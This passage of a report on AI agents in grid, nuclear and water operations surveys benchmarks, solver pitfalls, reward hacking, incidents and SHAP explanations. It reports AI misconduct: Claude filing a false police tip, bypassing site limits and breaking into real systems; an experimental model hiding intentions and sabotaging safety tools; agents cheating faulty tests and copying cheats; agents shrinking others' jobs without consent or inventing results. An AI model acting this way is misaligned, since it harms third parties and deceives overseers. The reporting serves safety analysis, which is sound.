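Grid operators routinely plan for the loss of any one line, but two can fail at once. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents can find the pairs whose loss would do the most damage. The 39-bus test network has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could run an exact calculation on 80 of them and then report the 20 it judged worst.

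GPT-5.5, the best of four LLMs, found 30% of the true worst 20 on average. A simple rule, checking the pairs that already carry the heaviest loads, found 51.9%. The agents had a tool that produced exactly this ranking, so GPT-5.5 would have done better by following it from top to bottom. Qwen3.5 relied on another ranking tool, which estimates how flows shift after an outage, and found 8.1%, about the same as random choice. Both tools worked as designed, and Qwen3.5 could not have learned from their output that it had picked the less useful one.

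The agents also left work unfinished. Command-R calculated some of the worst cases but submitted a report in only one of eight runs. None of the LLMs tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for shifting generation between plants. The test uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage limits, and GPT-5.5's results varied widely between the eight operating conditions. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the fact that a one-line rule did better.

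Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for a claim that a dangerous operating state is secure when no valid calculation supports it. Such a claim is the LLM equivalent of a detector missing a fault. The reader gets a reassuring report instead of an alarm, and good writing can make the claim harder to question.

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on work closer to a maintenance analyst's. Real utility records are confidential, so it used two years of generated hourly readings and 24,939 generated documents for 761 fictional devices. Nine LLMs answered 300 questions with search, file-reading and calculation tools, and were limited to 50 tool calls and five minutes per question. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

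The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 74.2%. It got 85.0% on tracking one device after an inspection and 88.9% on reassessing a fault report under given rules, but only 48.7% on comparing several devices. GLM-5.3 scored higher than GPT-5.6-Sol on the fault reports, at 96.7%, but got only 13.3% on the comparisons. A utility that tested GLM-5.3 only on single devices could easily conclude that it was ready to rank a whole fleet of transformers by condition.

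Models often found the evidence they needed but still answered incorrectly. On the single-device questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved 95.7% of the necessary evidence but got half the answers wrong, through errors such as misjudging when a reading first crossed a threshold. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about Kimi-K3, which used tools reliably but answered only 2.7% of the comparisons correctly. That case is less clear, because Kimi-K3 had read only about two-thirds of the necessary evidence. Some models failed much earlier, when calling the tools. For example, about four in five of Qwen3.8-Max's tool calls on the fault reports returned errors.

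Both benchmarks mostly cover a grid in a steady state. A companion project, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), covers how a grid behaves just after a disturbance and describes the use of agents in that area as still at an early stage.

### Tests of utility, nuclear and water knowledge

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization for the power industry, had 94 experts write and review questions in 35 areas of utility work. According to EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025), leading models scored 83–86% on multiple choice. Accuracy dropped by about 27 points when the models had to write short answers, and top models got only 46–71% on expert-level questions. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) reports that, with web search in both formats, GPT-5 fell from 88% on multiple choice to 67% on short answers,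 and Grok 4 fell from 88% to 52%.

Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. If GPT-5 could answer 67% of the questions without seeing options and guessed the rest from four options, it would score about 75%, but it scored 88%. The options also help because a model can pick out a correct answer that it would not have produced. Operators seldom get four options, so the short-answer scores better reflect how they would use an assistant.

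Web search raised scores by only 2–4%, much less than verified network data did in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment. The web may lack the right answer, and it has plenty of misleading ones. EPRI Journal therefore advises utilities to test the search component separately from the model. These results are for 2025 models, but EPRI updates *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* as new models appear. The hub still reports lower accuracy on expert-level questions and only slight help from search.

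Retrieval helped more on a nuclear licensing exam. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested models on 14 of the US nuclear regulator's past exam papers on engineering fundamentals. Human candidates needed 80% to pass. The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, an open model that a plant can run on a single workstation without sending data outside.

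By itself, Gemma scored 51.94% and passed none of the 14 exam papers. Retrieving passages from official handbooks raised its score to between 62% and 65%, depending on how the software split the text. Further training on 3,577 other exam questions with worked explanations raised it to 75.61%, and combining that training with retrieval raised it to 79.77%, enough to pass 8 papers. Before the training, retrieval worked best when the handbooks were split by section heading, but afterwards fixed-length chunks worked best. A plant that updates its model therefore needs to test its document search again.

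*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. The best, gpt-oss-120B, got about 79% overall. The models differed most on calculations. GPT-5.2 scored 80% on true-or-false questions and 67% on numerical ones, where the small Mistral 7B scored only 3%. The numerical marking was generous. It accepted any number within 15% of the reference, so the heating value for coal coke in the previous section, which was 13% too high, would have passed.

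The water sector has little comparable evidence. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) draws its questions from the abstracts of 100 recent research papers. It tests whether a model understands the science, which is quite different from knowing how to respond to an operating problem such as foam in a treatment tank.

### What tools leave unsolved

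A solver gives a correct answer to the problem it receives, but that may not be the problem the operator has. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, lists several ways the two problems can differ.

The agent may choose the wrong tool. A power-flow study calculates the voltages and flows once the grid has settled. It does not show whether the grid would settle after a fault, because that requires a separate study of the seconds after the fault. If the agent runs only the power-flow study and reports that the grid is secure, it has made a false-safe claim, even if every number in its report is right.

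The inputs may also be wrong. Engineers often express power as a fraction of a chosen base, so 0.5 means 50 megavolt-amperes on a base of 100 and 500 on a base of 1,000. If an agent combines files that use these two bases and doesn't convert the values, the solver can run without an error and return power flows that are wrong by a factor of ten. A retrieved standard can cause similar errors if it applies to another region, voltage level or year.

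Stale network data may be the hardest of these errors to notice. Suppose two identical lines share 1,000 MW, and each can carry 900 MW. The solver reports 500 MW on each, or 56% of the limit. But if a crew has taken one line out of service since the last data export, the other is carrying all 1,000 MW and is 11% over its limit. The LLM has quoted the solver correctly and the solver has solved its equations correctly, but the data are out of date. Chowdhury and colleagues' 97.5% shows how much verified data can help when they match the network in the question, but a utility has to keep its data matched to its network every day.

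Finally, the model can misread or misreport the result. Meng and colleagues caution that it may ignore solver warnings, for example when a calculation stops before reaching a valid solution. Shamseldein saw agents invent details of limit violations when answering follow-up questions instead of looking up the stored results. In other cases, the agent described a simulation from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", which made one run sound like independent confirmation. Code that copies numbers directly from the solver into the report, along with the time of the network data, would prevent many of these errors, but it would not catch wrong conclusions drawn from correct numbers.

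### What exam scores leave out

A model loses one mark on PS-HalluBench for either a false alarm or a missed violation, so two models with the same score can pose very different risks.

These scores also don't measure how often a model would be wrong in daily work. Chowdhury and colleagues made their questions deliberately difficult, so a model might do better on routine requests. It might also do worse, because exam questions rarely include a failed sensor, an abbreviation that only one substation uses or a colleague's half-finished note. Wang and colleagues warn against reading PowerBench scores as accuracy at any particular utility. The nuclear exam leaves out site-specific rules, technical specifications and emergency procedures, and a human who passes it must still take a site-specific written exam and an operating test.

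The number of requests also matters. At 97.5% accuracy, a model handling the California ISO's roughly 200 new transmission requests a day would get about five wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on which requests the errors affect and whether a reviewer catches them, and none of these benchmarks measured either. EPRI plans pilots at utilities that will measure trust and operational impact as well as accuracy. Until such results exist, a utility can use published benchmarks to rule out weak models, but it needs to test a strong model on its own network and documents before relying on it.

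## Why do AI systems behave in ways nobody planned, and what has happened so far?

Benchmarks test whether a model answers questions correctly. In service, an AI system also has tools, a goal and other systems to interact with, and it can behave in ways that no benchmark question would reveal. Such behaviour can come from tendencies that a model learns in training, from a goal that it meets in an unintended way, or from interaction among systems that each work as designed. Engineers can often find a bad tendency by testing the model alone, and a badly stated goal by watching a controller over a long run. Problems caused by interaction may appear only when many systems run together.

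### Habits that appear in training

Training tends to keep whatever helps an LLM with its training tasks, so the model develops abilities that developers did not write one by one. Only some of the resulting habits are useful. In one useful case, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by rewarding little besides correct final answers, and the model began to write longer reasoning and go back over its own steps.

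Suppose a utility trains an LLM on ten years of outage requests, of which reviewers approved 97%. A model that approved every request would agree with the reviewers 97% of the time, so training pushes the model towards approval whenever the evidence is unclear, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to do so. This causes harm when the model approves requests like the other 3%, which the reviewers were there to stop.

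A habit can also spread beyond the task that produced it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2025. An experimental model learned to cheat while being trained on real coding environments. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The researchers had picked environments they knew allowed cheating and had told the model about ways to cheat, so the experiment shows that a habit can spread in this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

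Researchers have disagreed about whether new abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed dozens of tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then rose steeply with model size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. If a task earns credit only when every step is right, gradual gains in accuracy per step can produce a steep rise in the score. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time earns credit 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step it earns credit 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time.

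Du and colleagues (2024) then found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring. Some jumps seem to be real, though many are not. Researchers have since turned more to predicting what a new model will be able to do. The origin of a jump hardly matters to a utility. A ten-step switching sequence is useful only if every step is right, so an assistant can go from useless to usable between two versions, or gain an ability that the utility never tested, without any sudden change inside the model.

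### Goals met in an unintended way

A controller that learns by trial and error adjusts its behaviour to raise a score, called a reward. The score is only a stand-in for what the operator wants. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 paper, uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where models overoptimize the stand-in without solving the real task.

Suppose a waterworks trains a pump scheduler in a simulator that runs from midnight to midnight. The scheduler must keep the tank at least 20% full and spend as little as possible on electricity. Water left in the tank at midnight adds nothing to its score, so the cheapest plan lets the level fall to 20% by then. This plan meets every instruction and scores perfectly in the simulator, but it would leave the town with almost no reserve for a fire or a burst main the next morning. Simulating a whole week would have exposed the flaw.

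Learned grid controllers in the research literature show a milder version of this. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues trained groups of controllers in simulation to keep voltages within 5% of the nominal value. Each controller adjusted the reactive power of rooftop solar equipment. Reactive power supports voltage but does no useful work, and moving it causes losses in the wires.

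The obvious penalty grows in proportion to the distance from nominal voltage. But a voltage 3% away from nominal is safe, and it still receives three-fifths of the penalty given at the 5% limit. A controller can therefore raise its score by using reactive power to correct voltages that need no correction. The researchers also tried a bowl-shaped penalty, shallow inside the safe range and steep outside it, which is closer to what a network operator wants. They ran their controllers only in simulation, where wasting reactive power has no real consequences.

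### Systems that each work as designed

Suppose the owners of 10,000 electric cars plug them into 7 kW chargers overnight, and each charger starts when the price of electricity falls below a threshold. At 1 a.m. the price drops and all of them start:

10,000 × 7 kW = 70,000 kW = 70 MW

A 70 MW change is about 0.1% of demand on the Texas grid, which peaks above 70,000 MW. On an island with a night-time demand of 350 MW, it is a fifth of the total, and the generators have only seconds to respond. The chargers may also switch on and off repeatedly. If their demand pushes the price back above the threshold, they stop, the price falls and they start again. With a new price every five minutes, 70 MW of demand would switch on or off every five minutes until the cars were full.

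Ordinary timers can produce the same step, as can controllers that have learned similar rules, like the battery controllers described earlier. Random delays are a partial remedy. British rules require smart chargers to apply one of up to ten minutes by default, which would turn the 70 MW step into a ramp of about 7 MW a minute.

A much larger step happened in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. A fault on a 230-kilovolt line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power almost together. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, put the lost demand at about 1,500 MW in its incident review. Many of the backup systems followed a fixed rule, with no AI involved, that switched them over after the third dip within a minute. The rule protected each data centre as intended, but the combined drop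 in demand left the grid with more generation than it needed.

Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Organising AI for safety*, look for weaknesses of this kind in proposals for AI-controlled microgrids, small networks that can disconnect from the main grid. They build on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are likely in systems where one event quickly follows another and leaves little chance to intervene. Power grids were one of Perrow's main examples. Gazos and colleagues suggest that AI may ease this problem because an adaptive controller leaves more slack than a rigid one. They also suggest that AI makes the interactions between parts harder to follow.

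They propose examining how complex a system's behaviour is, how tightly its parts depend on one another, where control is located, how quickly conditions change and how well the controllers adapt. The chargers do badly on most of these counts because control is spread across 10,000 places and no charger has any information about the others. The method can direct a designer's attention, but it is based on research papers and discussion rather than trials, and microgrid AI is still mostly at the research stage.

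### What Claude did on real websites

AI agents can turn an unplanned output into an unplanned action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

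One of the forms was for tips to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026), and left the name and contact fields empty. Sending a tip is a natural example task for a tip form, so the model met its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

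These are selected examples, so a utility cannot calculate from them how often an agent would do this. But the same thing could happen at a utility, where staff also use web forms to request outages, close work orders or acknowledge alarms. An agent asked to try out the outage system could file a real request if its link led to the live site.

A mistaken connection also led to four incidents that were more serious, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely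 in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. For a utility, the configuration error is more worrying than the hacking. If a test copy of a control system still had a live connection to the plant, an agent could operate a real breaker during an exercise.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Unplanned behaviour can also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. They could respond honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy it, which the instructions forbade.

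In one experiment, 7% of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it.

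When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, where even rejected code showed them how to pass the test.

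Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. In small teams, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. However, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if a cheat had already been accepted into the record.

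The spread of cheating had limits. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. A new agent that received only its predecessor's notes cheated slightly more often than one whose predecessor had seen an empty record (39% against 32%). Models also differed greatly, but a buyer cannot safely rank them from one experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

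Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results apply most directly to utilities that use teams of agents to write software. They may also apply to engineering studies, though nobody has tested this. For example, agents might prepare connection studies for a program that accepts any study showing no overloads. If one agent passes by raising a line's limit, and the accepted study goes into a shared folder, later agents can see how it cheated and that the cheat worked. Deleting the bad study may be better than marking it as rejected.

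### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents in a team can also fail by doing only what their own assignment requires. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models, each time comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

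No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and the teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

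Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to run the finished program on real data, discover the harm or try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, a gap that shrank to 4 points when the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation fitted the recommender less well.

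Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points.

The study's medical setting is far from a substation, but agents in infrastructure can divide work in a similar way. In a team building a transformer-fault detector, one agent could clean the data, another set the threshold and a third limit false alarms, without any of them running the finished detector on past faults. The California ISO's Genie also divides its work among several agents. Testing them one at a time, as its operators did in July 2025, can reveal errors in each agent but not gaps between them, such as a test that no agent runs. The study used only Anthropic's models, so the size of any such gap with other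 models is unknown.

### Agents that share a resource

Agents that work for different people have a further problem, since no one has given them a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where users competed for something scarce. In the four environments, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for releasing software, patients sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, and users made group orders and bookings. The paper compared one agent that served everybody with separate agents that could message each other.

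| What the users shared | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows the share of urgent patients who got a timely appointment without a patient they displaced being left with no appointment. In the group orders, a single agent met one user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

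With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the key request to the agent that placed the order, but the message had reached that agent's working text before it acted in only 47–67% of cases. When software blocked agents from ordering with unread messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again.

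Transmission grids have an advantage here because a central operator already decides between competing requests. Homes with batteries, chargers and heat pumps often have no such coordinator, and agents for thousands of households would draw on the same local lines. Paliskara and colleagues did not simulate electricity, so their percentages do not apply to power systems. The unread message is a more worrying parallel, because if one agent reports that a crew is still working on a line and another restores power before the report reaches it, the result could be fatal. To prevent this, utilities already require people to get confirmation before restoring power, and agents should have to meet the same requirement.

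### Incidents in service

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening. In a blog post three days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long for an answer.

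Asking for help is a sensible rule for a single car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars followed it at once and only a limited number of people could reply. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute but 30 arrive, 300 requests will be waiting after half an hour. A utility whose AI tools refer doubtful cases to the control room could face the same queue during a storm, when doubtful cases are most common. The disruption also spread from the grid to the roads, where cars with no fault of their own blocked streets because the power had failed. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

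AI's role in a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically access controls that gave broader permission than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It added that the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one region.

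The two accounts are partly compatible. Excessive permission made the deletion possible, and according to the newspaper, the agent chose to do it. A person with the same permission might have done the same, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system. The event is weak evidence that AI agents threaten cloud services, since the damage was small. It better illustrates how people can stop investigating too early once they label an incident "user error".

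The outages of November 2026 attracted much more suspicion of AI, with less reason. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the causes that the organizations gave:

- Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. The company traced the failure to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and ruled out AI and agents.
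- A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration on 13 November stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments on 16 November.
- Apple blamed an internal update for interruptions on 17 November. On the same day an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down during maintenance.

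The government and the companies reported no evidence that these disruptions were linked or that a cyberattack had occurred, and none of them named AI as a cause. However, AI was indirectly connected to one outage. It had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and organizations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after this patching, including at the NSA. Utilities could face the same pressure to patch quickly, and a control system that fails to restart afterwards can leave operators without their screens, even in a plant that uses no AI.

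### What incident reporting would miss

None of these incidents involved AI control of a power station or a waterworks, which is mildly reassuring. But the public record is a poor guide to how often AI fails in such places. Anyone on the street could see a stopped taxi, whereas few people see a wrong answer from an AI assistant inside a utility, and the reviewer who catches it will usually correct it and carry on.

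Whether an incident must be reported generally depends on how serious its consequences are. US utilities must tell the Department of Energy about events such as the loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more. A 70 MW step that the grid absorbs would not reach that threshold, and neither would a hallucinated line limit that a colleague notices in time. If utilities record these near misses, they can learn how their tools fail before a failure causes serious harm.

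Investigators may attribute even a large event to another cause. In the earlier example of the false line limit, an investigator would find an overload, a tree and a reviewer's approval. Unless the utility has kept the assistant's answer, the model version and the documents the assistant retrieved, the investigator is likely to blame the reviewer. The Amazon dispute shows that whether an event counts as an AI failure can depend on how its cause is labelled, even when the company knows that an agent took part.

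Organizations miss some failures in the AI systems they run. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins like those described above and found three. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. Few utilities keep such complete records or could search them, and many would depend on a vendor for the logs.

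A lack of reports is weak evidence that no failures occurred. Suppose a reporting scheme picks up one in ten AI failures at a group of utilities. If there were 20 failures in a year, the scheme would record none about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To estimate a rate, investigators would also need to know how often staff use each tool, because three errors in 100 answers and three in a million call for different responses.

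### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

In a February 2026 press release, *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*, the consultancy Gartner nonetheless predicts that this will happen by 2028. It expects the cause to be an accident, such as a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, rather than an attack. In its main example, a badly configured model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner recommends an override that only authorized operators can use, realistic tests of every change on a simulated copy of the system, and monitoring that can reverse a bad change.

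The mechanism is possible, and the data-centre disconnections in Virginia show how quickly automatic protection can take a large load off the grid. But the release gives no probability, method or past cases from which to estimate a rate. It also assumes that power networks already rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time, but the Texas tools described earlier forecast demand and battery storage, and most of the others advise staff. For one configuration error to black out a country, AI would need direct control over a large share of the grid, and the independent protections would have to fail or make matters worse.

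The forecast may also be hard to judge when its date arrives, because Gartner does not define how much of a country's infrastructure must stop, or for how long. The parties to a real shutdown could also disagree about whether the AI or its configuration was at fault, much as Amazon and the *Financial Times* did. Gartner's advice on overrides and testing is sensible even if the prediction proves wrong, but a utility that needs a number for its risk calculations will need other sources, starting with a count of its own near misses.

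## Why are AI models hard to explain, and what can explanation methods show?

Good records can show what an AI model did, but often not why. Even full access to the model may not explain it, because a neural network's parameters are a long list of numbers, and no single number stands for "hot oil" or "overloaded line".

A protective relay is much easier to explain than an AI model. A simple one follows a rule such as "open the breaker if the current exceeds 600 amperes for half a second". If it opens a breaker, an engineer can compare the recorded current with the rule. Physical equations are just as easy to explain. The heat a wire produces each second is its resistance times the square of the current, and engineers can measure both.

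A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each one combines the values it receives, using weights that training has adjusted to reduce errors. Nothing in training reserves a unit for one concept. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain that a single neuron typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions. One likely reason is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a tiny network uses two units to represent three transformer faults:

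| Fault | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | 1.0 | 0 |
| Failed fan | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Oil leak | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The two values together identify the fault, but on its own, a reading of −0.5 in unit 1 could mean a failed fan or a leak. If all three faults occur at once, the values in each unit add up to zero, the same reading as for a healthy transformer. The arrangement works only because the faults rarely coincide. Large models have thousands of units in each layer and no table like this one to show what the values mean.

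Inputs also interact, so no single weight is "the effect of temperature". For example, hot oil may raise the predicted risk sharply on a cool night but hardly at all on a hot afternoon. After retraining, people also cannot tell why a model's behaviour has changed, which *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, calls "update opacity". An engineer who raises a relay's setting from 600 to 650 amperes knows which cases will turn out differently, whereas retraining can change millions of weights at once.

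### What people need from an explanation

A control-room operator needs to know within seconds which equipment to check. *ASTRO* (2026), which presents a fault and attack detector for industrial plants, notes that operators must understand an alert to act on it without risking a costly false shutdown. An incident investigator has more time but needs to know why the model produced a particular output and what would have changed it. An auditor needs to know how the model behaves across thousands of cases and whether it relies on inputs that make engineering sense. A list of three suspicious sensors may be enough for the operator, but it contains almost none of the information the auditor needs.

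*The Black Box Problem* summarizes four principles that NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached each output, and the system should operate only within the conditions its designers intended. The third principle is the hardest to check. A clear explanation that misstates how the model reached its output can send a crew to the wrong pump. Even an accurate explanation may not lead operators to better decisions.

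### Dividing an alarm between two sensors

SHAP is a popular method for explaining predictive models. It divides a model's output among its inputs, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a transformer will fail. With no information about this transformer, it gives a baseline risk of 0.10. With the oil temperature alone it gives 0.40, with the level of dissolved gas alone 0.30, and with both 0.80. The amount each reading adds depends on which one comes first, so Shapley's rule averages over the possible orders:

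| Order | Temperature adds | Gas adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Gas first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | **0.40** | **0.30** |

The general formula for the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when given only the inputs in S. The sum covers every such set. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

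The contributions always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, in this case 0.70, but they do not show the interaction between the readings. On their own, hot oil adds 0.30 and gas adds 0.20, which would bring the risk to only 0.60. The remaining 0.20 arises because both readings are high together, and the formula gives half of it to each. An engineer might consider that combination the most important clue. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticizes SHAP and similar methods for concentrating on individual readings and missing how sensors and actuators affect one another. It proposes scoring the interactions instead.

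**Correlated sensors** can change the ranking. Suppose the transformer has a second temperature probe that always agrees with the first. SHAP has to fill in the readings it leaves out, and some versions estimate them from the remaining sensors. Either probe then reveals the temperature, so the two share the credit and get 0.18 each. Gas now ranks first with 0.33, although neither the transformer nor the alarm has changed. Other versions fill in each missing reading independently. If the model uses only the first probe, these versions give that probe 0.40, the second probe 0 and gas 0.30. The first approach better describes what the readings reveal about the risk, and the second better describes which inputs the model uses.

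**The choice of baseline** matters as much. The software usually takes replacement readings from a set of past records. If those records all come from summer afternoons when the oil was as hot as it is now, the baseline risk is 0.40. Temperature then contributes nothing, and gas contributes the remaining 0.40. Both answers are correct, because one compares the current risk with an average day and the other compares it with other hot days. An operator who sees only a bar chart cannot tell which comparison was made. For a US load forecaster, *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) used a baseline of 500 past records balanced by season and temperature. It also resampled the set 20 times to check whether the ranking of inputs stayed the same. Any utility using SHAP could run the same check.

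Attribution also does not establish cause. If a transformer's cooling fan fails, the oil heats up and gas may form. When the model has no input for the fan, SHAP can only divide the alarm between temperature and gas. It would give the same result if the transformer were healthy but faulty sensors produced the same readings. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that power-system studies often interpret inputs with high scores as critical parts of the system, because changing them changes the model's output. This is good evidence about the model, but it is evidence about the grid only to the extent that the model represents the grid correctly.

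### How well attribution finds the faulty component

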